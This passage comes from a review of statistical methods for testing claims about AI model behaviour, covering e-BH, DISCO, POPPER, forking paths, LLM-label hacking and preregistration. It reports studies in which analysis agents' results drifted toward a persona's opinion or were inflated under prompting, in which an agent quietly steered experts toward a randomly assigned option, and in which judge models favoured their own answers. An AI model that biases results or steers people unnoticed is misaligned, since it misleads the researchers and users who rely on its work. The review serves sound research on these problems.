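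*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) shows why the guarantee holds however much the rules overlap. Suppose the procedure accepts R rules. Each false rule it accepts adds 1/R to the false share of the list. That rule passed because its e-value was at least K/(Rα), so 1/R is at most α/K times its e-value. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false candidates. There are at most K of these e-values and each averages at most 1, so their sum averages at most K and the false share averages at most α. This needs no assumption about overlap, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the quantities depend on one another. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives the slightly stronger limit αK₀/K, where K₀ is the number of false candidates.

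*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the procedure's actual FDR is often far below the target, so it is stricter than it needs to be and misses true discoveries.

The proof also assumes K is fixed. If the agent decides when to stop proposing rules, it can break the guarantee by stopping as soon as a false rule gets a lucky score, because K is then small in exactly the runs where a small K lets the false rule pass. Declaring a large K in advance avoids this, but as the table shows, it can eliminate every discovery.

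One alternative is alpha-investing, which Abuah uses for claims about AI leaderboards. The experimenter starts with a budget for false positives, stakes part of it on each test, and gets a reward when a claim passes. The experimenter doesn't need to know in advance how many tests there will be, but the order of the tests can change which claims pass. In one of Abuah's examples, two claims have p-values of 0.002 and 0.014. If the stronger claim is tested first, it passes at a stake of 0.0125, the reward raises the next stake to 0.019, and the weaker claim passes too. In the opposite order, the weaker claim fails at 0.0125 and only the stronger one passes.

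### How DISCO lets the number of rules vary

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO to use e-BH with the number of rules the agent actually tested. On their recipe task, the agent had 900 queries in rounds of 30, so it could test at most 30 rules. If it used three rounds for each rule, it would test only ten. Ordinary e-BH would still have to use K = 30, which makes every limit three times as high as it would be with K = 10.

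In each round, DISCO picks a rule, sends a new batch of queries, calculates a p-value, converts it to an e-value and multiplies the rule's running e-value by it. With κ = 0.5, if a rule has p-values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 in three rounds, its running e-value is 3.5 after the first round, 17.7 after the second and 51 after the third. When the queries run out, e-BH decides which rules to report. The guarantee depends on four assumptions.

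DISCO permanently stops testing a rule once its e-value reaches a ceiling (50 in the experiments with AI models) or it has been tested for a maximum number of rounds (three in those experiments). These limits give a false rule little chance to reach a very high e-value by luck. The agent also abandoned rules whose e-value fell below 0.99, which at κ = 0.5 happens whenever the first p-value is above about 0.26.

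In DISCO, the part of the agent that picks the next rule receives only the range each e-value is in, such as "moderate evidence", and never the exact e-value or the target model's answers. This solves the problem with K, the number of rules tested. K can depend on the range of a false rule's e-value, but within that range it doesn't depend on the exact value. Like Thresholdout, DISCO guards against false findings by restricting the information available to the search.

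The researchers must know how p-values are distributed when a rule is false. They can then simulate how often false rules reach the ceiling and how high their e-values are when they don't.

**No memory.** The target model's answer must depend only on the current prompt. A model meets this condition if its developer doesn't change it and it keeps no memory between chats.

The bound itself is

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K_max × P_H.

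A false rule that stays below the ceiling has an average e-value for each possible number of rounds, and E_A is the largest of these averages. P_H is the probability that a false rule reaches the ceiling, and K_max is the largest number of rules the agent could test. The first term covers runs in which no false rule reaches the ceiling. The second covers the remaining runs in the worst case, with every rule reported in them counted as false.

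With α = 0.05, κ = 0.5, a ceiling of 200 and at most 30 rules, the bound is 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006 = 0.052. With κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, it is 0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026 = 0.12, so the final step would need a stricter α to keep the FDR at 5%. Without the third assumption, the fallback bound is α + K_max/ceiling, which is over 60% for 30 rules and a ceiling of 50.

For the experiments with AI models, the researchers used a version of the bound that they calculated after the run, based on what DISCO had done. This version holds only if no false rule reached the ceiling, and they estimated the probability of that at about 97% on average.

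### Measuring false discoveries without an answer key

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviors, so Madras and colleagues estimated each method's FDR by retesting every reported rule with 100 new queries. The simplest estimate counts a rule as false if its new p-value is above 0.05, but this mislabels some true rules that have weak effects.

The main estimate of the FDR uses a method from the statistician John Storey. When a rule is false because there is no effect at all, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About half of such rules therefore have p-values above 0.5, while true rules rarely do, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates the number of false rules. If 5 of 20 reported rules have p-values above 0.5, about 10 are false and the estimated FDR is 50%.

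The two estimates can differ a lot. For the agent that kept a research log on the recipe task, with Gemini as both agent and target, 33% of rules failed the simple check, but the Storey estimate was 19%. The Storey estimate can be too high when the true effect is the opposite of what a rule claims. For example, one agent reported that an image model completed the mirror image of half-hidden Chinese characters less than 90% of the time. In the new test, the model succeeded 95 times out of 100, which gives p = 0.98. Such rules almost always have p-values above 0.5, so the estimate counts each of them twice.

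### What the experiments found

The researchers' two text tasks were the recipe comparison and a search for topics on which a model avoids hedging words such as "perhaps". The three image tasks were about the color of cats, whether people appear right-handed, and whether a model can complete a symmetrical pattern. One confirmed rule was that prompts for a gentle cat produce orange cats more often than prompts for an angry cat.

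Five discovery agents relied on their own judgment. Two sent queries across a fixed list of categories, one with a single sample per query and the other with repeated samples. A third, "adaptive red teaming", looked for unusual cases and adjusted its queries based on the answers. The fourth was the research-log agent, and the fifth only asked the target model about itself. The table gives Storey estimates of the FDR and the average number of rules per run that passed the new test. Arrows show the change when the researchers reserved half the queries for testing and applied e-BH with a target FDR of 10%.

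| Method | FDR, text | Confirmed rules, text | FDR, images | Confirmed rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 93% → 1% | 1.0 → 0.5 | 67% → 19% | 3.6 → 2.4 |
| Fixed categories | 70% → 2% | 1.3 → 0.3 | 67% → 7% | 2.0 → 1.3 |
| Fixed categories, repeated samples | 63% → 2% | 2.2 → 1.5 | 59% → 10% | 2.6 → 1.4 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% → 0% | 3.1 → 2.6 | 51% → 10% | 3.7 → 2.7 |
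| Research log | 27% → 2% | 4.0 → 3.0 | 53% → 10% | 3.5 → 2.4 |
| DISCO | 0% | 7.1 | 1% | 6.9 |

Without e-BH, the FDRs for single tasks varied even more than these averages. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent's judgment can evidently be good, but a user would have to check the rules to know whether it was.

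Some of the 36% average loss in true discoveries comes from e-BH's strict limits, and some from having only half as many queries for the search. Even with e-BH, the FDR sometimes stayed above the target. On the handedness task, it was 29% for the agent that asked the model about itself. The researchers suspect that some of this agent's rules were too poorly defined to test properly, a problem no statistical procedure can fix.

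DISCO found more confirmed rules on average than any of the five agents, even without e-BH. Part of this advantage may come from the preset maximum length of the agents' lists, which averaged about 7.5 rules on text tasks. A fairer comparison is with a similar round-by-round search that used e-BH with a number of rules fixed in advance, which found 4.4 confirmed rules on text tasks and 4.1 on image tasks. On the symmetry task, however, DISCO found 1.05 confirmed rules, slightly fewer than the 1.25 found by the research-log agent with e-BH.

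Hiding the scores didn't seem to hurt the search. The DISCO figures average two versions, one that hides exact scores and one that reveals both the scores and the target model's answers but has a weaker guarantee. The version with hidden scores found 8.9 confirmed rules on text tasks, compared with 5.3 for the other. Since the guarantees also differ, this doesn't prove that hiding the scores helps.

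A much simpler method, which reports any rule whose e-value reaches 1/α without correcting for the number of rules, also did well. On text tasks, it found 7.9 confirmed rules with an FDR of about 1%. But it exceeded the target FDR in a simulation where real patterns were rare, so its success with AI models may depend on agents that propose plausible rules.

A rule that passes the 100-query check may still fail on prompts generated in a different way, and e-values can't fix this. Madras and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

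### Testing one hypothesis in several ways

One remedy is to test each rule with several kinds of experiment. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that does this for scientific hypotheses. One language model agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis (a sub-hypothesis), and another tests it. POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value with the same formula as DISCO, then multiplies the e-values. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, and stops without accepting it if that hasn't happened after a maximum number of tests.

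One example was the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune protein interleukin-2. A test of physical interactions between proteins gave p = 1, which halved the evidence to 0.5. A correlation between gene activity levels in different tissues gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third experiment failed to produce a p-value. A study of rare genetic variants then gave p = 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.8, which matches the formula if the failed experiment also counts as p = 1. POPPER did about as well as nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, and took a tenth of the time.

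POPPER limits the chance of accepting any given false hypothesis, but it doesn't control the false discovery rate across a list of hypotheses, so anyone who uses it to test many still needs a correction such as e-BH.

It also assumes that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every sub-test is true as well. A language model checks whether each experiment is relevant, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that check is. Relevance is hard to judge in the ZAP70 example because two genes can be active in the same immune cells without one regulating the other. The correlation could therefore be real even if the hypothesis is false.

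Behavioral rules often violate this assumption. Suppose French ratatouille recipes are longer in 70% of pairs when the request asks for detail and in 30% when it asks for brevity, and the two kinds of request are equally common. French recipes are then longer in 50% of pairs overall, so the rule that they are usually longer is false. But a sub-test using only detailed requests would produce strong evidence for the rule, and POPPER would count that evidence toward the whole rule. Madras and colleagues decided against sub-hypotheses for this reason and instead asked their agents to state in detail how to test each rule.

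### In defense of error-prone search

A search with a high FDR can still be worth running if someone will retest the leads, and Madras and colleagues accept that the untested agents may be valuable. Abuah's system keeps such leads separate from findings. An analyst can describe the data as much as she likes, and only her claims that a difference is real count against the error budget.

But checking leads takes queries. On the recipe task with Gemini as agent and target, asking the model about itself used no recipe queries, but checking the 7.5 rules it gave took 750 queries, at 100 each, and confirmed one. The research-log agent used 900 queries to search and 750 to check, or about 390 per confirmed rule. DISCO used 900 queries and found 7.7 confirmed rules, or about 120 queries each. Even if the user rechecks all of DISCO's rules, the total is only about 220 queries per confirmed rule. For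 rules like these, a search that tests as it goes produces more reliable leads and takes fewer queries per confirmed rule.

Free exploration is easier to justify when nobody knows what kind of rule to look for. With hidden scores, the part of DISCO that proposes rules never receives the target model's answers, so it can't notice something strange in them as a person reading transcripts could. A low FDR also gives no information about the behaviors a search missed, which may matter more to an auditor.

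E-values can connect the two kinds of search. An agent could explore freely, write down a rule, and then test it on a small batch of new answers. If the e-value is only 3, the rule is still just a lead, but the next team can multiply its own e-value by 3 instead of starting over. The answers that first suggested the rule can't count toward the combined e-value.

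## The garden of forking paths in experiments on models

Corrections for multiple testing adjust for the number of tests run. But an experimenter who runs only one test can still have a much higher risk of a false positive than the p-value suggests, if different data would have led them to choose a different test.

Suppose an experimenter expects the target model to write longer recipes in French than in English, and collects pairs of recipes for soups, stews, salads and desserts. The model has no such tendency for any of the four. The experimenter plots the results, notices that the French recipes are longer mainly for desserts, and thinks of a plausible explanation. France is famous for its pastry, so the model's training data probably included many detailed French dessert recipes. The experimenter then runs one significance test, on desserts, at the 5% level.

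If the pattern had been strongest for soups, the experimenter could have thought of a good reason to test soups just as easily. A false positive therefore occurs whenever the strongest of the four patterns passes the test. If the data for each kind of dish are independent, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the experimenter would also have accepted shorter French recipes as a finding, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

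In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) named this problem after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the choices about what to measure, exclude and compare. In a planned test, the researcher fixes φ before seeing y. In the garden of forking paths, φ depends on the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)). The researcher sees only one dataset, and therefore only one φ(y), which feels like the obvious choice.

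Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticize researchers for tests they never ran, because a p-value depends on data that never occurred. It measures how often a result this extreme would turn up if there were no effect, and calculating that requires knowing how the researcher would have analyzed the other data.

Gelman and Loken's examples come from psychology. Two studies published in the same journal in 2013 compared women at the fertile stage of the menstrual cycle with women at other stages. The first counted days 6 to 14 as fertile, compared them with all other days, and found that fertile women wore red or pink more often. The second compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, left out the rest, and found that fertility moved single and married women's votes in opposite directions. The first team replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believed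 them, but pointed out that an effect for red alone, for pink alone or for only one age group would also have fit the hypothesis.

Some forks look like routine quality control. In Rubin's (2017) account of *the garden of forking paths*, a researcher drops a question from a questionnaire if it agrees poorly with the other questions in the current sample. An experimenter who scores a model's honesty by asking a judge model five questions about each answer might drop one of the five for the same reason. With another sample, the question would have stayed in, and the experimenter would have tested a slightly different definition of honesty.

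### P-hacking, HARKing and open multiple testing

Imagine four reports that all contain the sentence "French dessert recipes are longer (p = 0.03)".

The first experimenter tested all four kinds of dish and published all four p-values. This is open multiple testing, so readers can apply a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125, and see that the dessert result doesn't pass.

The second ran the same four tests but reported only the dessert result, which is p-hacking (also called fishing). The same correction would work, but readers don't know to apply it because they don't know about the other three tests.

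The third experimenter looked at the plot and ran one test, so there are no hidden tests to disclose. But even an honest experimenter can't say how many different tests other data would have led them to run.

The fourth came up with the pastry theory only after seeing the result, then wrote the introduction as if the theory had come first. Methodologists call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It misrepresents when the hypothesis arose, whether the researcher p-hacked or ran only one test.

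Gelman and Loken came to regret having used the word "fishing". Researchers who know they ran only one test hear it as an accusation of cheating and conclude that the problem doesn't affect them.

A discovery agent that reads its own log and decides what to test next constantly makes choices that depend on the data, the φ(y) kind. DISCO removes some of these choices by fixing each test before any prompts exist.

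### Multiplying the choices

A specification is one complete set of choices for an experiment and its analysis. For the recipe rule, an experimenter might reasonably choose among:

- 3 versions of the target model
- 4 wordings of the request
- 2 sampling temperatures (how random the model's answers are)
- 3 measures of length: words, characters or tokens
- 2 treatments of answers that hit the length limit: keep or drop
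- 2 statistical tests

That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 288 specifications, and every further two-way choice doubles the number. If the model has no tendency and each test has a 5% false positive rate, an average of 14 of the 288 will be significant. These false positives cluster because the specifications share much of their data, so many experiments will have none and a few will have dozens.

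*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices open to researchers in such experiments. Some are easy to overlook, such as whether to resend a request after a refusal, how many tokens the model may use in each condition, and whether an instruction goes in the system message or the user's message.

Vaccaro then tested whether language models show anchoring, a well-documented human bias in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate toward it. For example, people who have just considered whether a river is longer than 8,000 kilometers give higher estimates of its length than people who have considered whether it is longer than 800. She combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the truth, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430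 specifications. For each one she calculated an anchoring index, which is zero when the anchor has no effect and usually between 0.3 and 0.6 for people.

The results ran from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.0. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report that language models have a human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias. The researcher could even report the bias in three models from different families, which would make it look robust, although there are 84 ways to pick three models out of nine and readers would not know about the other six.

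Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. The spread isn't all error, since some models may be more prone to anchoring than others, and some questions may be more likely to produce it. She counts each of the five questions as a separate specification, while most researchers would average over them. Averaging would leave 486 specifications, probably with a narrower range of results.

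### Why low cost makes it worse

Vaccaro attributes the risk to the number of defensible choices and the cost of trying another one. Experiments on people offer many choices, but each new version requires recruiting and paying participants. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Behavioral experiments on AI models offer many choices, and trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies. Published papers usually don't mention the discarded versions.

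In 2023, Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate people in economic experiments, saw little benefit in registering a plan for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that expense used to discourage people from searching through specifications, and now something else has to. She compares such experiments to reviews of published studies, which anyone can also reanalyze endlessly at almost no cost. Researchers who conduct those reviews now widely endorse registering their plans.

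Horton's side could put more emphasis on how low cost makes results easier to check. Someone who doubts a result can rerun the experiment with other prompts for a few dollars, which is rarely possible with a study of people. Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces only the path the researchers chose, and that reviewers with deadlines seldom try the others.

### When a language model labels the data

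Many experiments use a language model to label texts before any statistical test, and the choice of model and prompt adds another set of forks. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from these choices, intended or not. LLM hacking differs from p-hacking in that it changes the data rather than the researcher's analysis of it.

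Even a fairly accurate labeler can report a difference that does not exist. Suppose a target model hedges in 30% of its answers in both English and French. A judge model recognizes 90% of the hedges in English but only 70% in French, and never labels an answer as hedged when it isn't. With 1,000 answers in each language, it labels 94% of all answers correctly. But it reports hedging in 27% of English answers and 21% of French ones, a difference with a p-value of about 0.002. Collecting more answers would make this false difference look more certain.

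Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks, such as identifying the political position in a text. The tasks came from 21 published datasets. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They then compared each conclusion with the one reached using human labels.

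In the study, accidental risk is the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration (a model, a prompt and its settings) leads to the wrong conclusion. It was 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. Missing a real effect was more common than finding one that didn't exist. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for some ways of classifying ideology.

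They also measured feasibility, the share of hypotheses for which at least one tested configuration gives a particular wrong conclusion. A person who wanted a false positive could get one for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. They could also hide 98.1% of the real effects, or get a significant result in the wrong direction for 68.3% of them.

These figures depend on treating the human labels as correct. If an effect has p = 0.04 with human labels and p = 0.06 with a model's labels, it counts as an error, although the evidence is almost the same. Some of the 31% must come from cases like this, and error rates approached 70% for p-values near 0.05. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. But better models may not remove the problem, because a model's accuracy on the task explained much less of the variation in risk than the task itself did.

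When the researchers used only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate fell to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. But a test on 100 labels misses many real effects. Statistical corrections for the model's errors brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

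### Agents that start with an opinion

Teams of human researchers often reach different results from the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for those players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarizes a larger project by Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, in which over 450 researchers reanalyzed the data behind 100 published papers. About 74% of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original effect size. Results from experiments were 15% to 20% more robust than results from observational data, which is mildly encouraging for experiments on models.

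Language model agents can now do the whole analysis, and Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that these agents disagree in a similar way. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how an agent's starting opinion affects its results. They wrote two opposing personas for each of four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether a certain ratio of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each persona was a short paragraph stating a belief, followed by an instruction to analyze the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

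Twenty agents per persona, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then worked on each question. Each agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results, and fitted ten more, for ten rounds in total. At the end it picked one of its 100 models to report.

On the immigration question, the effects reported by agents with the pro-immigration persona averaged 0.020 higher than those reported by the anti-immigration agents. The gap was 0.028 among 42 human teams with a stated view on immigration, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. Opposing personas also produced different results on the other three questions.

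The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.008, about 40% of its original size, so a gap that large could arise without any real link.

The agents logged every model they fitted, so the researchers could follow how the gap developed. In the first round, the personas got nearly identical results. Two agents saw the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and decided to adjust for them next. Either reaction is reasonable, and this is what Gelman and Loken mean by φ(y). The gap grew from round to round, and again when each agent chose which model to report.

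A reader would have had trouble noticing this. A separate AI reviewer, looking for any error serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy, passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). A majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 reports (78%), although the experts often disagreed. Both the AI and the experts saw only a summary of the final analysis, so they could not have known about the other 99 analyses.

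The design gave the agents a lot of freedom, since each had to fit 100 models and report one. This is closer to p-hacking than to a single data-dependent test, even though nobody told the agents to search for a result. It may also explain why earlier studies found less bias. One of them, by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), was about whether Claude Code and Codex p-hack. According to Miao and colleagues, that study and the one by Bertran and colleagues found that explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, while hinting at a direction shifted them only modestly.

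Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, distinguish the choice of methods from the rule for turning an estimate into a conclusion. In 20 runs of Claude Code and Codex on another immigration question, the methods varied but the estimates were consistent, and interpretation was the step most open to influence. Two agents can agree that an effect is −0.001 but disagree on whether to call it "negative" or "negligible".

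### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported analysis is. The p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often other data would give a result this extreme. The m-value holds the data fixed and asks how often other reasonable analyses would. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the reasonable ones,

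m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀).

Suppose an experimenter reports that the French recipe is longer in 62% of pairs. Someone else runs 200 reasonable specifications on the same answers, and 5 of them give 62% or more, so the reported figure is near the top of the results. The m-value is 2 × 5/200 = 0.05. If the reported analysis were a random pick from the 200, an m-value this low would occur about 5% of the time.

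For the immigration question, the researchers collected every model fitted by 60 agents, 20 each with a pro, an anti and a neutral persona. After review, 4,392 analyses remained. Excluding the most extreme 5%, their Z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strong negative effect or a significant positive one. Building the set cost about $100.

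Of the human teams' 897 analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected from random picks. Among the statistically significant human analyses, the share was 40%, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme because the human teams considered a wider range of methods.

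The m-value depends on which analyses are in the set. If we added 200 more specifications to the recipe example, all counting tokens instead of words, and 45 of them gave 62% or more, the m-value would rise to 2 × 50/400 = 0.25, although neither the report nor the data had changed. Rebuilding the immigration set with a different company's agent gave very similar m-values, which is reassuring, but both sets used the same personas and the same list of choices. Miao and colleagues therefore say that anyone who reports an m-value should also report how they produced the set.

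The m-value also doesn't measure whether a result is correct. When it is low, the unusual analysis may be the only one that handles the data properly, and even when it is high, all the analyses may share a mistake, such as prompts that favor one answer.

### An adviser with a random preference

In the studies by Miao and colleagues, agents worked alone. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) at Anthropic tested what happens when an expert works with an agent and remains in charge. They asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code. The work included four decisions with two defensible options each. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

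A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The participants didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The evidence for the agent's influence is weaker for the final recommendation than for the four decisions. Its preference moved the recommendation by an estimated 17 percentage points (p = 0.069).

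The result matters most for how people interpret agreement between teams. If two analysts worked separately on four such decisions, each with two equally likely options, they would make all four the same way 6% of the time. If each worked with an agent that had the same preferences, and followed it 86% of the time, they would match on all four about 33% of the time. A reader of both reports may take that match as independent confirmation.

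### Preregistration

The most direct remedy is to write down φ before seeing the data. Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the methods and the analysis plan, with a date, before collecting data. Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI models asks for:

- the exact model version, the sampling settings, the token limits and the date of access
- the full text of every prompt, since small changes in wording can change the results
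- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for deciding
- the judge model's version and prompt, if there is a judge model
- what to do with refusals and malformed answers
- the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried
- any variations for checking robustness, with a promise to report all of them
- a statement that data collection has not begun

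The plan may contain branches, such as adding 500 tokens of context if the model gets less than 20% of the pilot questions right. Researchers can also explore freely, as long as they label the results as exploratory.

Researchers can get around preregistration by searching first and registering the version that worked. Vaccaro's remedy is to disclose the pilot history, though she admits that people can lie about it. The harm depends on whether the final test uses new data. If a researcher tries 2,430 specifications, registers the best one and then runs it on fresh prompts, the new p-value is valid, and a pattern that arose by chance will probably disappear. A real pattern that occurs only with one model and one prompt will still appear, and readers who don't see the pilot history may take it for a general one. Resending the old prompts at a low temperature is not a new test, because the model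 may return nearly the same answers.

Gelman and Loken had doubts about preregistration for their own work. They analyze existing data on elections and opinion polls, and their best ideas came from looking at the data. For fields where new data are easy to get, they recommend an exploratory study followed by a registered replication. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a strong link between political attitudes and performance on a visual task. Before publishing, Nosek and his colleagues repeated the study with a new sample and a fixed plan. They had estimated a 99% chance of replicating the result, but got p = 0.59. The same approach suits experiments on language models well, because new data are even easier to get from a model than from volunteers.

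A plan also doesn't protect an analysis from the influence of an adviser who helps write the plan. If the farming analysts had registered their four decisions after talking to the agent, the plan would have included the agent's random preferences. The researchers who ran that trial registered their own analysis plan only after the first 17 of the 50 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

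### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Preregistration commits a researcher to one path, but another researcher might reasonably have picked a different one. A multiverse analysis instead runs every defensible specification and reports the full range of results. A specification curve is used to display and test those results. It plots them from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath, so readers can see which choices matter. On the immigration question, the curve from Miao and colleagues showed mostly negative effects when immigration was measured by the number of immigrants already in a country, and mostly positive effects when it was measured by new arrivals.

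The specifications share data, so counting how many are significant isn't a test in itself. The experimenter can turn the count into a test by comparing it with counts from shuffled data. For the recipe rule, they randomly swap the labels "French" and "English" within each pair, run all 288 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the real data give 60 significant specifications and 20 of the 1,000 shuffled datasets give at least that many, the p-value for the whole set is about 0.02.

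The hard part of a multiverse analysis is deciding which specifications to include. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a warning by Del Giudice and Gangestad that a multiverse can become a "black hole" if nobody justifies the alternatives in it. Adding a hundred poor specifications can hide a real effect or make a fragile one look typical. Lists of choices can also be too short. When Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 decisions from their agents' analyses into a fixed list of categories, about a third did not fit, and at least one of those changed the conclusion. To address this, ForkSCOPE extracts the choices from the agents' code instead of starting with a list. People still judge which choices are acceptable.

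Vaccaro suggests combining the two remedies by registering the multiverse, including the models, prompts, settings and a rule for summarizing the results. This would be far too expensive for most studies of people. The recipe rule would need 24 sets of queries to cover three model versions, four wordings and two temperatures, and the other choices only require reanalyzing the same answers.

### If the hypothesis was poor to begin with

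Preregistration doesn't make a poor hypothesis good, as critics often point out. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed rules, 950 of them false, about 47 false rules would pass even if the agent had registered an exact plan for every test. Preregistration also can't fix a rule that is too vague to test, or a measure of honesty that actually measures politeness.

Preregistration has the narrower purpose of keeping the false positive rate at the stated 5%. If the experimenter could choose among four subgroups and two directions after seeing the data, as in the dessert example, the rate would be 34%, and about 327 of the 950 false rules would pass instead of 47. A registered plan also makes a poor hypothesis easier to recognize. A reader who finds "French recipes are longer for desserts but not for soups" in a plan written before any data existed will want to know why anyone expected that,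 and the experimenter can't yet have fitted an explanation to the results.

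## Language models as authors and judges of rules about other models

A registered plan fixes how an experimenter will test a rule, but language models often write the rule and score the answers, and each job adds its own errors.

### Proposing, labeling and deciding

Proposing a rule about a model, labeling its answers and deciding whether the rule holds are separate roles, even when one language model fills all three. For example, GPT-5 might read 40 answers and propose that a retrained model flatters users more than the original did. A judge model would then label 2,000 new answers as flattering or not, and a statistical test would check whether the two models' rates of flattery differ.

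A language model that proposes rules can base them on its expectations instead of the data. For example, a model that associates France with elaborate cooking may predict long French recipes regardless of what the answers contain. Madras and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing their comparison agents to ground every rule in their observations. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) check for it with an acceptance rate, the share of a method's rules that a judge model accepts on the same data the proposer used. This check catches rules that never had any support, but the accepted rules still need to be tested on held-out data.

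A proposer can also write a rule so vague that it fits almost anything, such as "Model A produces better responses", an example from Kempf and colleagues. A judge can nearly always find some way in which one of two answers is better, so this rule could pass a test without predicting anything specific. A rule such as "Praises the user's work before answering the question" is much easier to refute.

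*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) cites evidence that judge models are biased toward answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves.

The language models that propose and judge rules can also make the same mistake. If both confuse politeness with flattery, and retraining made the model being studied more polite, the test will confirm the false rule that it became more flattering. Held-out data won't reveal the mistake, because the model's answers there are more polite too.

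Using a judge from another company helps, but less than it would if the judges' errors were independent. Two judges that each mislabel 10% of answers will both be wrong on 1% if their errors are independent, and on 10% if they always make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels.

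### Comparing a model before and after a change

Pope and colleagues divide the roles among different models. Their program compares an original model with a changed version of it in four steps:

1. **Match the prompts.** The program groups prompts by topic and sends the same ones to both models. Each group is a context.
2. **Propose a rule.** GPT-5 reads 20 pairs of answers from one context and describes how the two models differ, in at most about 100 words. It doesn't know what the change was.
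3. **Label new answers.** A Qwen model receives the rule and one held-out prompt with one answer, but not the name of the model that wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the text fits the rule's description of the original model. It rates between 80 and 400 answers per rule, half from each model.
4. **Decide.** A statistical test checks whether the original model's answers tend to score higher. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at 5%.

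The researchers measure how well a rule separates the models by its AUC, the chance that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the changed model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

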